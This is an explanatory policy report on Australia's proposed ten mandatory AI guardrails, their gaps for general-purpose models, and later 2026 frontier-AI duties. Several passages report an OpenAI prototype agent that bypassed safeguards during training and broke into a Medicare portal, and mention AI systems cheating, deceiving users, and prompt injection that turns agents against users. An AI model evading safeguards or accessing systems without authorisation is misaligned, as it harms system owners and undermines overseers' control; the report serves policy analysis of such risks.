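# Are mandatory guardrails sufficient for the risks of general-purpose AI models?

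## What are mandatory guardrails, and what would make them sufficient?

Mandatory guardrails are legal duties on organisations that develop or use artificial intelligence (AI). The term is used mainly in Australian policy, where it refers to ten duties that the federal government proposed in September 2024 for AI in high-risk settings, such as managing risks, testing before release and giving people a way to complain. The government wanted to apply the same duties to general-purpose AI, the type of technology behind ChatGPT, and asked the public whether they would be enough. It shelved the proposal in December 2025. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website, the government announced a different and shorter set of duties for the companies that build the most capable models.

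Engineers often use "guardrail" to mean a filter inside an AI product. Such a filter is one kind of safeguard, a term that covers technical and operational measures such as training a model to refuse certain requests or restricting who can use it. A guardrail in the legal sense may require a company to have safeguards, or only to produce paperwork about them.

### A chatbot and the model inside it

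The government set out its proposal in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), which is also the source of most of the vocabulary. It uses ChatGPT to illustrate the difference between an AI system and an AI model. The ChatGPT app is an AI system, meaning the whole product that a person uses. GPT-4, which powered the app at the time, is an AI model, and it can also be built into other systems, such as a bank's customer-service assistant or a school's maths tutor.

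That flexibility makes GPT-4 a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. The department, adapting wording from a Canadian bill, defined one as a model that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes, either directly or inside other systems. The definition depends on what the model can do, regardless of what its maker intended. A domain-specific system, which the department calls "narrow AI", does one defined job, such as recognising speech, and would need a redesign to do another.

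OpenAI is GPT-4's developer because it trained the model, and a deployer because it supplies the app to the public. The bank is also a deployer, and its customers are end users, on whom the guardrails would have placed no duties. If the bank retrains the model on its own call transcripts, it may become a developer too, because the department counts anyone who adapts or combines models as one. The department asked for advice on how much a deployer should be able to change a model before that happens. How the bank gets the model also matters, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers and sells access keeps control of it, whereas others can alter a model as they like once it is published for download.

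### Duties before harm, liability after it

Most law on dangerous products works through liability. Someone who is harmed sues or complains, and the prospect of paying makes the next company more careful. A preventive duty applies before anyone is harmed. Australia already regulates medicines and medical devices this way, requiring manufacturers to meet safety obligations before a product reaches the market. The ten guardrails are also preventive. Even the one on complaints would require a company to set up a process before anyone had cause to use it.

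The Department of Industry, Science and Resources preferred prevention because harm from AI can spread through an economy quickly, some of it could be catastrophic, and litigation is slow and expensive. Harm can also be hard to prove, since a job applicant rejected by a résumé filter may never learn that there was a filter, let alone why it rejected them.

The same preference has since appeared elsewhere in Australian policy. In July 2026 the Attorney-General's Department listed a planned Digital Duty of Care, which would require AI companies to build in safety and deal with potential harm proactively. Gadens' *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities* contrasts this with the current Online Safety Act, which relies on users' complaints.

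Besides the compliance bill, prevention has the drawback that someone must decide in advance what the company has to do. A court deciding on liability can look at the damage and work backwards. Deciding in advance is difficult but manageable for a medicine with a stated use, and much harder for a model whose uses nobody has listed. Much of the disagreement about GPAI stems from this difficulty.

The department wrote that the preventive guardrails would have to operate alongside laws that hold organisations accountable when harm occurs. Whether the guardrails are sufficient is therefore a question about one part of a larger body of law, and it would be unfair to blame them for every harm that the other laws ought to address.

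### Where the question comes from

Under the 2024 proposal, an AI system could count as high-risk because of a known or foreseeable use. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources offered principles for judging this, such as considering the danger to people's rights or health. Software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would qualify, but software that fills in payroll forms from attendance data probably would not.

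General-purpose models came in by another route. They carry the foreseeable risks, the department reasoned, and unforeseeable ones on top, because people can apply them in contexts that nobody designed them for. By the time a harm becomes foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it. So the department proposed to apply the guardrails to all GPAI models. (The paper is not quite consistent on this. An earlier passage confines the category to "advanced, highly-capable GPAI models", which is a much smaller group.)

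Question 11 of the consultation followed from that proposal: "Are the proposed mandatory guardrails sufficient to address the risks of GPAI?" The wording is stricter than in Question 8, where the consultation asked only whether the guardrails "appropriately mitigate" the risks of AI in high-risk settings. The second half of Question 11 was about how the government could adapt the guardrails to different models, such as low-risk and high-risk ones. This is hard to reconcile with the reason for covering every model. If nobody can foresee how a general-purpose model will be used, it is not obvious who could certify one as low-risk beforehand, or on what grounds.

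The policy has changed direction twice since:

- January 2024: the government's interim response to an earlier consultation reports a broad consensus that voluntary commitments by companies are not enough to prevent harm.
- September 2024: the government publishes the ten proposed guardrails and Question 11.
- 2 December 2025: the government releases its National AI Plan and stops work on the guardrails, as Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, reported.
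- 18 June 2026: an OpenAI agent takes information without authorisation from a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI informs the government in September.
- 15 July 2026: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces mandatory Australian Standards for AI.
- 10 November 2026: the government announces six duties for frontier AI companies, meaning those that build the most capable models, and a regulator to enforce them.

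Few observers expected the government's second change of policy. In May, Kosterit (2026) noted in *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan* that the government had declined to proceed only "at this time", but expected guidance and amendments to existing laws instead of AI-specific legislation. That was a fair reading of the Plan, and it remained accurate for about seven weeks, until the July standards. Those standards had little to do with model safety. The media release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, *AI in Australia's interests*, is mostly about copyright and data centres' use of power and water. Legislation is due in early 2027.

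The November duties are to go into the same legislation, according to So's *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (2026). They cover security, serious risks, incident reports, independent assessment, published safety frameworks and adaptation to changing rules. That article describes the regulator as already established, but an Associated Press report in The New Indian Express, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026), describes it as planned, with the size of the penalties still to come. The 2026 duties differ from the 2024 guardrails in content and also apply more narrowly, to frontier companies alone. The guardrails would have covered every general-purpose model and many domain-specific systems.

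### Four groups of risk

Whether a set of duties is enough depends on the risk. The risks of general-purpose AI vary widely, but they fall roughly into four groups.

Misuse occurs when a person uses a working model to cause harm. Hacking is the clearest current example. In an annex to a government advisory, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, warns that frontier AI is cutting the time attackers need to exploit a software weakness from days to hours, according to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*. The advisory, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, tells government bodies to expect a "vulnerability storm", because frontier AI makes known flaws and outdated systems more dangerous.

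Malfunction and loss of control can cause harm without any user intending it. In the portal breach of June 2026, for example, a prototype OpenAI model bypassed safeguards during training and hacked into the website, according to CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, has argued in a speech that AI systems already cheat and deceive in ways their creators never intended, and that the time to act is while such behaviour remains in the testing lab. But the model in the June breach reached a live government site while still in training, so the lab may contain such behaviour less reliably than his argument requires.

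Harm to individuals includes discrimination, breaches of privacy and fake sexual images. The 2024 proposals paper cited a count of almost 150,000 new deepfake pornographic videos on the 40 most used sites in the first nine months of 2023, more than in all earlier years combined. *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' chapter on safety in the National AI Plan, later pointed to criminal penalties for non-consensual deepfakes and said the government was considering further restrictions on "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

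Society-wide harm is damage to something people share, such as an election. In *AI in Australia's interests*, the speech that launched the July standards, Albanese (2026) said that extremists and state actors already use AI for propaganda aimed at young people and for disinformation against democracies. Liability is weakest for this kind of harm, because a voter who heard a convincing fake recording two days before the polls, as happened in Slovakia in 2023, has no obvious claim against anybody.

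The groups overlap because misuse and malfunction describe how a harm comes about, while the other two describe who bears it. Making a fake nude of someone, for example, is misuse and also harms an individual. The division is still useful because a measure that works against one danger can be irrelevant to another. Better security may keep thieves from copying a model but do nothing about bias in its answers.

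### What "sufficient" would take

Whatever duties the law imposes, some risk remains after a company has met them all. "Sufficient" has a definite meaning only once someone has specified how much of this residual risk is acceptable.

Whether a safeguard is good enough depends on how much harm each failure could cause as well as how often it fails. If a chatbot handles 100 million requests a day and its safeguards fail once in a million requests, they fail 100 times a day. Most people would tolerate 100 rude replies a day, but 100 sets of working instructions for an attack on a hospital's computers would be a disaster, and perhaps even one a year would be.

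The Department of Industry, Science and Resources did not set an acceptable level of risk. Its risk-management guardrail would have had companies eliminate risks where they could and contain or mitigate the rest, in proportion to severity and likelihood. For a severe enough risk, a company might have had to reconsider releasing the product at all. Each company would, in effect, have judged how much risk could remain, and an assessor checking compliance would have had no figure to check against. This approach has some merit, since a single number could hardly suit both a maths tutor and a tool that finds software flaws. But without a set level, two people who agree on every fact about the guardrails could still give opposite answers to Question 11. The 2026 policy has not set a level so far either. Albanese accepted some residual risk in July, without specifying how much, when he said that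 the government was not trying to legislate for every possible risk, because doing so could cost Australia investment.

A duty can also be necessary without being sufficient. The government can hardly respond to a breach it doesn't know about, so some duty to report incidents promptly seems necessary. Such a duty could have prevented most of the three-month delay before OpenAI told the government about the portal, but it would not have kept the agent out. Someone can therefore answer "no" to Question 11 and still want all ten guardrails in law.

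Even with an acceptable level of risk agreed, four conditions would have to hold before a set of duties could be called sufficient:

1. The duties cover the risk. This is already in some doubt for the 2024 design. The risk-management guardrail aimed at "known or foreseeable" risks, while the department's reason for singling out general-purpose models was that some of their risks are neither.
2. The required measures work. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), which introduces work by independent experts for the International AI Safety Report, describes safeguards against misuse as improved but still fragile against sophisticated attacks. If so, a company could comply in full and still release a model that a determined attacker can turn to harm.
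3. Companies comply, and a regulator can make them. The same update counts 12 companies that published safety frameworks for frontier AI in 2025, with mixed implementation and commitments that outsiders find difficult to verify. Those commitments were voluntary. A legal duty could improve matters, provided the regulator can see inside the company and punish what it finds, which is harder when the developer is overseas, as most developers of highly capable models are for Australia.
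4. The duties keep up with the technology. In September 2024 the department described AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, as limited or at an early stage. Twenty-one months later one of them broke into the Medicare portal.

All of these conditions must be met at once for the same risk. Guardrails fail if the required test misses the danger, even when the requirement is well enforced, or if companies can skip an excellent test. Whether guardrails are sufficient may well differ between risks such as bias in hiring and hacking.

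The department anticipated the fourth condition, writing that the guardrails "are not static" and would evolve, partly because best practice in managing AI would change. Question 11 therefore has no permanent answer, since duties that are adequate for one generation of models may not be for the next. Whether the guardrails are sufficient also depends less on the wording of the ten duties and more on who revises them and how fast they can do it. If Parliament receives the new legislation in early 2027 as planned, more than two years will have passed since the government first consulted on mandatory duties.

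## What would the ten guardrails require of a general-purpose model?

Under the ten guardrails, the developer of a general-purpose model would have had to plan for risks, check its training data, test the model, document it and certify that it had done all this. Deployers would have had lighter versions of most of these duties. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wanted each task to go to whichever organisation was best placed to do it. OpenAI, for example, knows how it trained GPT-4 and can change the model. A bank whose customer-service assistant runs on GPT-4 knows much less about the model, but it knows its customers and what they ask for.

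Most of the guardrails' text covers high-risk AI systems in general. The clauses on general-purpose AI are scattered through it, often as a sentence or two inside a longer paragraph, and they make some duties much heavier.

### Governance, risks and data (guardrails 1 to 3)

Guardrail 1, on accountability, would require the developer to document who is responsible for what, how it manages data and risk, and how it trains its staff. The company as a whole would answer for compliance, whoever the document names. The text is inconsistent about publication. One sentence requires it only where it serves the public interest, such as when a general-purpose model is in wide use, but the next paragraph requires it of every organisation. GPT-4's developer would have to publish under either version. The bank would publish its own document, including who oversees the assistant.

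Guardrail 2, on risk management, changes the most for general-purpose models. Their developers would have to address risks "against all foreseeable use cases by their clients", while each client would assess only its own use. If a bank used OpenAI's model, for example, OpenAI would have to consider use not only by banks but also by schools, hospitals and any other plausible customer. It would also have to consider weaknesses in the model itself, such as bias or security flaws. Both the developer and the client would have to consider the effects on people, community groups and society before anyone used the system.

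The attachment that divides the duties gives deployers the job of watching for unforeseen risks. This makes some sense because deployers see the model in use. But the bank sees only its own assistant, so it has no way of knowing if a criminal uses the same model through another product to write malicious software. However, Guardrail 2 requires every organisation to have some way of identifying new risks, so the developer could not leave the whole job to its clients.

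Guardrail 3 would require developers to obtain training data legally, check its quality, look for bias and disclose their sources. The data must not contain child sexual abuse material or intimate images shared without consent. These requirements are manageable for a résumé filter trained on a company's own files. Developers of general-purpose models, however, often scrape their data from the internet, which makes it hard to verify that it contains no illegal material. It is also not obvious what data would be "fit for purpose" for a model with no particular purpose. The text doesn't specify who would receive the list of sources or how detailed it would have to be. The EU AI Act, which the department used as a model, requires a public summary. The bank would be responsible only for data it added, such as its call transcripts.

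### Testing, oversight and labels (guardrails 4 to 6)

Guardrail 4 would require tests before a system goes on the market and monitoring afterwards. Testers would normally measure how well a system does its intended job. The developer of a facial recognition system, for instance, would check its accuracy for different social groups.

Developers of general-purpose models would also have to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. The tests would look for dangerous capabilities and for emergent ones, which appear during training without anyone having planned them. The attachment adds evaluations of the training data, the model's architecture and its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The text does not define "dangerous". Guardrail 4 also does not specify what a developer must do after finding a dangerous capability,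 so the developer would have to choose a remedy under guardrail 2. All this assumes that tests can find the dangers in time.

Guardrail 5 would require human oversight. The developer would build in ways for people to understand the system and intervene, and the deployer would train the people who do so. Where nobody can realistically follow the system in real time, someone should be able to review its decisions later and reverse them. The requirement that people "effectively understand" the system would be hard to meet if taken literally, because, according to the same paper, even experts have a limited understanding of what the most advanced models produce.

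Guardrail 6 would require the bank to tell customers when AI makes or informs a decision about them, and when they are talking to an AI system. Both companies would also have to use their best efforts to make AI-generated text, images, audio and video detectable as such. OpenAI would build in a way to label this content where technically feasible, and the bank would apply the labels.

In guardrail 6, "best efforts" means using the methods the company itself judges to be the best available, with reference to relevant standards. A company could therefore comply even if its labels often failed. The department chose this wording because even the best watermarks (hidden marks in a model's output) had technical drawbacks.

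### Complaints, records and certificates (guardrails 7 to 10)

Guardrail 7 is the only one that places no duty on developers as such. The bank would have to set up a process for complaints, put someone in charge of it and give complainants enough information to make a case. OpenAI would need its own process because it deploys ChatGPT.

Guardrail 8 would require developers to tell deployers about a model's capabilities, limitations and risks, the sources of its training data and the main design decisions, with some protection for trade secrets. Deployers would have to report adverse incidents and significant failures to the developer, so that the developer could improve the model.

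Guardrail 9 is mostly about record-keeping. A developer would have to document the design, test results, data and measures against risk, and give these records to the authorities on request. Anyone training a large, state-of-the-art general-purpose model with "potentially dangerous emergent capabilities" would also have to disclose the training run to the government without being asked.

The clause does not define "large". Elsewhere in the consultation, the department suggested compute thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, but as a possible way to decide which models are high-risk. The other half of the condition, about dangerous capabilities, is odder because if a capability is emergent, the developer may not know whether the clause applies until late in training, or afterwards. The department's answer, as far as it gave one, was that the computing power behind a model can be a significant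 predictor of its risk. That would support a plain compute threshold, which might make the words about dangerous capabilities unnecessary.

Under guardrail 10, the developer would need a conformity assessment before the system went on the market and periodically after that. The developer could do the assessment itself or have an outside firm or a government body do it. If the bank retrained the model in a way that significantly affected compliance, a new assessment would be required, although the attachment says only that one "may" be necessary. A company that passed would receive a certificate it could show to the public. The certificate would confirm compliance with the guardrails, largely on the basis of the company's own records, but would not certify that the model is safe.

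### Which risks the duties reach

The table below rates how each of the ten guardrails would affect each of the four groups of risk. The ratings are this report's own analysis of the text, as the department made no such comparison. "Direct" means that complying with the guardrail would itself make harm less likely or less serious. "Indirect" means that complying would produce information or assign responsibility, but someone would still have to act. "None" means that there is no clear way the guardrail would reduce the risk.

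| Guardrail | Misuse | Malfunction and loss of control | Harm to individuals | Society-wide harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Indirect: names who must deal with abuse | Indirect: names who must deal with faults | Indirect: trained staff make fewer mistakes | Indirect: outsiders can criticise published policies |
| 2. Risk management | Direct: developer must mitigate foreseeable abuse | Direct: developer must mitigate known and foreseeable faults | Direct: covers bias in the model | Direct: covers effects on society, but each company handles only its own share |
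| 3. Data and security | Direct but narrow: security hinders theft and tampering | Direct but narrow: better data prevents some errors | Direct: requires lawful data and work on bias | Indirect: less bias for many deployers to repeat |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Indirect: reveals dangerous capabilities without removing them | Indirect: reveals faults without fixing them | Indirect: reveals unequal error rates | Indirect: monitoring may reveal wide effects, probably late |
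| 5. Human oversight | Indirect: staff may notice abuse, unless they are the abusers | Direct: a person can step in | Direct: a person can reverse a decision | None: an overseer sees one system, not its sum with others |
| 6. Notices and labels | Direct but narrow: labels make deception harder | None: a notice does not change the model's behaviour | Indirect: people learn that there is a decision to challenge | Direct: fewer people fall for a labelled fake |
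| 7. Complaints | None: a hacker's victim rarely knows which model the hacker used | Indirect: complaints reveal faults | Direct: the company can correct a wrong decision | None: no single person has a clear complaint |
| 8. Information sharing | Indirect: deployers learn what abuse to expect | Indirect: developers learn of failures and can fix them | Indirect: deployers learn of known biases | Indirect: developers learn how fakes spread |
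| 9. Records and disclosure | Indirect: government learns of powerful models | Indirect: records help investigators find causes | Indirect: records can serve as evidence | Indirect: a regulator can compare companies |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Indirect: confirms that adversarial tests took place | Indirect: prompts a new check after major changes | Indirect: confirms that a complaints process exists | Indirect: confirms that labelling is in place |

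Twelve of the 40 judgements are "direct", 24 are "indirect" and four are "none". Individuals get the most direct protection, from four guardrails, and society as a whole gets the least, from two. This fits the origins of the list. Most of the guardrails would suit a system that makes decisions about people, such as a résumé filter, where there is someone to notify and a decision to reverse.

Protection against misuse depends heavily on guardrail 2, because the other two direct duties cover only theft, tampering and deception. A hacker who pays for access to a model and uses it to find software flaws would face little beyond whatever safeguards the developer had chosen under guardrail 2.

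The marks do not measure how strong each duty is, and one good direct duty may matter more than nine indirect ones. The testing row is the most debatable, because a test that finds a danger triggers the duty to mitigate it. Guardrails 2 and 4 together may therefore achieve more than the table suggests.

### Following a procedure and achieving a result

Much of the list is indirect because most of the guardrails are process duties, which require a company to do certain things, such as have a plan or keep records. An outcome duty requires it to achieve a result, such as keeping a risk below a stated level. For example, a restaurant that must keep its fridge below five degrees has an outcome duty. If it only has to log the temperature, it has a process duty, which it can meet even when the fridge is too warm.

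The guardrails contain a few outcome duties. Training data must be free of certain illegal images, whatever procedure the developer followed, and deployers must tell people when they are talking to an AI system. The aim of Guardrail 4 is "specific, objective and measurable performance metrics", but it sets none. Guardrail 6 requires only best efforts to make labels detectable, so it is not an outcome duty either. None of the ten guardrails limits how much help a model may give an attacker or how often its safeguards may fail.

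Suppose two developers find in testing that their models can help a beginner break into a company's network. The first adds filters, measures how often they fail and delays the release until failures are rare. The second adds a weaker filter, writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and releases the model the next day. Both have identified a risk, chosen a mitigation and kept records, so an assessor could plausibly certify both.

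A regulator might object that the second developer's filter was too weak, because guardrail 2 requires measures in proportion to the severity and likelihood of the risk. This requirement is probably the strongest tool in the text, but to use it the regulator would need its own view of how much risk is too much. Whether the guardrails are sufficient could therefore depend on how careful developers are and how confident the regulator is, even if the wording stays the same.

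There is still a good case for process duties. An outcome duty needs a measurable outcome, and it is hard to see how a statute could put a number on the chance that a general-purpose model will contribute to a serious cyberattack. A wrong number might be worse than none. Process duties can start earlier, and they produce the test results and incident histories that a government would need to set a limit later. *Mandatory Guardrails*, a respondent's summary of its submission to the consultation, argues that the duty to identify and manage foreseeable risks "could make a real difference when applied to leading AI labs", although the submission also criticised the plan to apply one set of guardrails to every model.

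The government is now considering a duty between the two kinds. According to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, it may become a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable precautions against harmful behaviour by its models. A court would not need a numerical limit to apply such a law. It would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough, not just whether the company had written them down.

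### What the text leaves out

Four omissions matter for general-purpose models, though one of them is only partial.

None of the guardrails sets **a level of risk that forbids release**. Guardrail 2 comes closest. It says that risk mitigation "could" involve finding risks so severe that a company ought to reconsider deploying the system "in the desired use case", but the company could reconsider and still deploy it. The reference to a use case also suits deployers better than developers. The bank could drop a plan to let the assistant decide on loans and keep it for simple questions, but a developer deciding whether to release a general-purpose model has no single use case to drop. In Question 4, the department asked whether the government should ban some high-risk uses, as the EU has done. Such a ban would not limit what a model can do, and a hacker would ignore it.

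The guardrails would not require developers to report incidents to the government. Under guardrail 8, deployers would report incidents to developers. A regulator could demand records under guardrail 9, but only if it knew there was something to ask about. The omission seems deliberate, because the Department of Industry, Science and Resources noted that the EU requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to its AI Office, but did not propose the same for Australia.

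In a submission on proposed powers to restrict high-risk technology vendors, Good Ancestors argued that the government lacks the information to use those powers against risks from AI. The submission recommended mandatory transparency from developers and a mechanism for reporting incidents. After the portal breach, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). One was to consider making companies report cyber incidents and "misaligned behavior", which roughly means a model acting against its developer's intentions. Depending on the drafting, that could include near misses inside a laboratory.

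The text includes some duties that cover training and internal use. Guardrail 3 applies to training data, guardrail 9 applies to large training runs, and the department wanted companies to manage risk throughout a system's life. The definition of a deployer includes organisations that use a system internally, so a developer whose staff work with an unreleased model might count as a deployer.

But the two main checks, testing under guardrail 4 and the conformity assessment under guardrail 10, come later. Both are due before the system goes on the market. The paper's summary mentions testing during development, but guardrail 4 sets no earlier deadline. The attachment requires the conformity assessment before the system "is deployed", which could be earlier if internal use counts as deployment. No guardrail specifically requires a developer to test a model partway through training, or to control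 which outside computers it can reach in the meantime. If CNA's description is right, the OpenAI model that broke into the Medicare portal was a prototype still in training.

**A security standard for model weights.** Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Guardrail 3, whose title begins with "Protect AI systems", requires "appropriate" cybersecurity measures, but its details are about storing data securely and preventing unauthorised access to it. The guardrails mention weights only in the attachment's entry on testing, which would have developers evaluate them but does not mention protecting them. The text also doesn't specify what kind of attacker the developer must be able to keep out. Stopping a lone criminal and stopping a foreign intelligence service require very different levels of protection, and a developer could reasonably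 call either level appropriate.

The six duties of November 2026 would fill much of this gap. According to So, frontier companies would have to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment, and report cybersecurity incidents to the government. They would also have to allow independent assessment of their models, whereas guardrail 10 would have let developers assess themselves. Neither So nor White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, mentions a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back, so the first omission seems to remain. The newer list also has no separate duties on biased training data, labels or complaints.

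### Details that were meant to come later

The department published the ten guardrails as a proposal for comment and asked which ones to add or remove. It wrote that the government would have to tailor the guardrails to the risks of each system, and gave the difference between a general-purpose model and a narrow one as its example. It left enforcement undecided until the government had chosen between amending existing laws and passing a new AI Act.

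Technical standards could have supplied much of the missing detail. In the EU, the AI Act sets a broad duty, standards bodies work out how to meet it, and a company can follow the standard to show that it complies. The department suggested that Australia might do the same. The guardrails set no security level for model weights, but a standard under guardrail 3 could have specified one, and a standard under guardrail 4 could have described which tests to run at which points in training.

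The standards the department cited fell short of this. The one it described at greatest length, ISO/IEC 42001, gives high-level guidance on managing AI, such as how to assign responsibility and assess impacts, so it would have added more process. Two others deal with software testing and with bias. For adversarial testing, the department pointed to guidelines that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was still developing. Standards for dangerous capabilities might well have followed, but none were available to developers in September 2024.

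A limit on release is harder to leave to a standard. Engineers on a committee can define a test for hacking ability, but how much risk the public should bear is a political choice that would be odd to settle in a technical document. Incident reporting more clearly needs a legal requirement, because a standard can explain how to carry out a legal duty but can't create one. The department would have needed an eleventh guardrail, or a different version of the eighth, to make companies notify a government office.

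## Should general-purpose models be treated differently from domain-specific systems?

Under the 2024 proposal, the guardrails would have applied to domain-specific systems only when their use was high-risk, but to general-purpose models regardless of use. Question 6 of the consultation was whether the guardrails should apply to all general-purpose models.

Treating general-purpose models differently makes sense for some duties, because a model's developer is usually the only company that can do much about its dangerous abilities or hidden flaws. This argument is much weaker for a small general-purpose model than for a powerful one, since it depends on how capable the model is and how many people rely on it. When the harm comes from one particular use, such as a wrong decision about a loan, there is little reason to have separate rules for general-purpose and domain-specific systems.

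### Why a general-purpose model might need its own rules

A law that regulates uses must name the dangerous ones, but some uses of a general-purpose model do not exist yet. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) expect such models to open up new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity, which few legislators can foresee. Developers can also be surprised by what their models can do. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that in one test its strongest models beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this task, which is a step in designing gene therapies.

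Guardrail 2 would have made developers plan for every foreseeable use by their clients. But if nobody can foresee how a general-purpose model will be used, developers can't either, so the guardrail would only have moved the guesswork to them. That is a fair criticism of guardrail 2, but a weaker criticism of a duty to test for abilities, because a tester can measure how well a model finds software flaws without knowing who will want to find them.

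Some dangerous abilities also fall outside any regulated sector. Rules for banks and hospitals work because these institutions want to stay in business. Someone who uses a model to break into a company's network or grow a pathogen has no licence to lose and will not write an impact assessment. If the law regulates only how models are used, nobody has to address these abilities until someone commits a crime.

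In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that defences against misuse belong mainly at the places where attackers strike. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the email. Such defences are worth having anyway, but they take time to build and install, and frontier AI is already speeding up attacks. Slowing down the attackers' tools gives defenders more time to put these protections in place.

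The argument from control is that companies using a general-purpose model often can't inspect or change it. Suppose GPT-4 gives worse answers to customers who write imperfect English. A bank that uses it may notice, but it can't inspect the training data or repair a model that runs on OpenAI's servers. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, opposed exempting general-purpose AI from the EU's AI Act for this reason. It argued that an exemption would put sole responsibility on companies that lack the resources, access and ability to deal with all the risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will have little chance of noticing and may themselves be deceived.

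However, developers also lack information, because they don't see the bank's customers. The argument also doesn't fully apply to open-weight models, which the bank could download and retrain. So it supports holding developers responsible for what they built, but it doesn't justify exempting the bank from responsibility.

Scale also matters. A flaw in a résumé filter affects people who apply to the firms that bought it, whereas a flaw in a popular general-purpose model can appear in every product built on it at the same time. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare the developer of such a model to a large bank, whose failure would spread through the economy. One of their examples is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to make an AI agent act against its user; an attack that works on one product may well work on thousands.

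But the damage here comes from wide use, and narrow software can be widely used too. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, which had a single job, crashed millions of Windows computers. This is a good argument for extra duties on any model that many others depend on, but not for extra duties on a general-purpose model with 200 users.

Agents also raise a problem because one task can cross several sectors. An agent that arranges a patient's trip to a specialist might read her email, pay from her bank account and log in to a government website. The health, finance and privacy regulators would each be responsible for part of this, but none would be responsible for the agent itself. In the Medicare portal breach, the model was still in training, so there was apparently no deployer to regulate in any sector.

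Breaking into a computer is already illegal in every sector, but such offences generally require intent, and no report so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended the breach. A duty on the developer to prevent such breaches would apply regardless of intent.

### The case for looking at the use instead

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that models lack the context needed to recognize misuse. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a link, about an urgent deadline, for example. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all, including honest marketing.

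They find the same pattern in other cases, where a "safe" model would do exactly what it should and still contribute to the harm. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about ordinary biology. A propagandist can ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading part later. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

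This argument is convincing for single requests, and Narayanan and Kapoor limit its scope. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also think the argument is weaker for bias and accidents, and that it makes sense to study models when the worry is bad medical or legal advice, so the argument applies mostly to misuse.

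Even in that case, part of the argument is now out of date. An agent that gathers information about its target, writes the email, takes over the account and copies the files has most of the context that a model asked only to write the email lacks. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged the extra risk from open-weight models that find software flaws to be low. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of defenders. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting such flaws.

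Their point about biology, that the information is easy to find but the practical work is hard, has held up better. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's tests of a newer model, Mythos 5.2. In an exercise about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report from these exercises has scored above three out of ten for feasibility. The model saves a lot of time but has not yet produced plans that experts think would work.

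Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. This seems right, but the reply doesn't specify which measures belong where. Narayanan and Kapoor want anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, because a company that can see hundreds of requests from one account has better evidence of the user's intentions than a model processing one request. Their proposal would itself create a special duty, which in practice would fall mainly on the companies that run general-purpose models.

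Another objection is that "general-purpose" describes the breadth of a model's abilities, not their danger. The term covers a small chatbot that writes limericks and summarises meetings, but not a specialised protein-design model that might help someone make a virus more dangerous. Breadth is still a warning sign, because a model that can do many things is more likely to have an ability that nobody looked for. But it is a poor way to decide who should have the heaviest duties, and most proposals add some measure of capability or scale.

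Critics also worry that rules for models burden harmless uses, since a novelist and a hacker get the same restricted product. But rules for uses can be more burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI that could materially affect someone's access to opportunities and services such as jobs, insurance or education. They argue that, read literally, the bill might have required an employer to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Caputo (2025) points out that rules for large developers at least put the cost on companies that can afford it.

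Finally, one legal tradition is to write laws that are neutral between technologies. A neutral law against fraud covers both letters and chatbots, and doesn't need rewriting every time the technology changes. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney told the consultation that most Australian legislation works this way, but that this is only the default. Some laws single out a technology, and the institute has drafted a model law for facial recognition. Neutral laws are good at forbidding results, such as discrimination, but less suited to making companies search their products for unknown abilities, because few products other than general-purpose models have such abilities.

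### What Australians told the government

The Reserve Bank of Australia, the country's central bank, doubted that the department had drawn a clear line between general-purpose models and domain-specific systems. The department's definitions depend on a difference between adapting a model and redesigning it. The bank's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* gives the example of a simple statistical model that sorts flowers, which someone could change to sort trees. If that change counts as adapting the model, the flower sorter is general-purpose AI, and the government would have classed it as high-risk.

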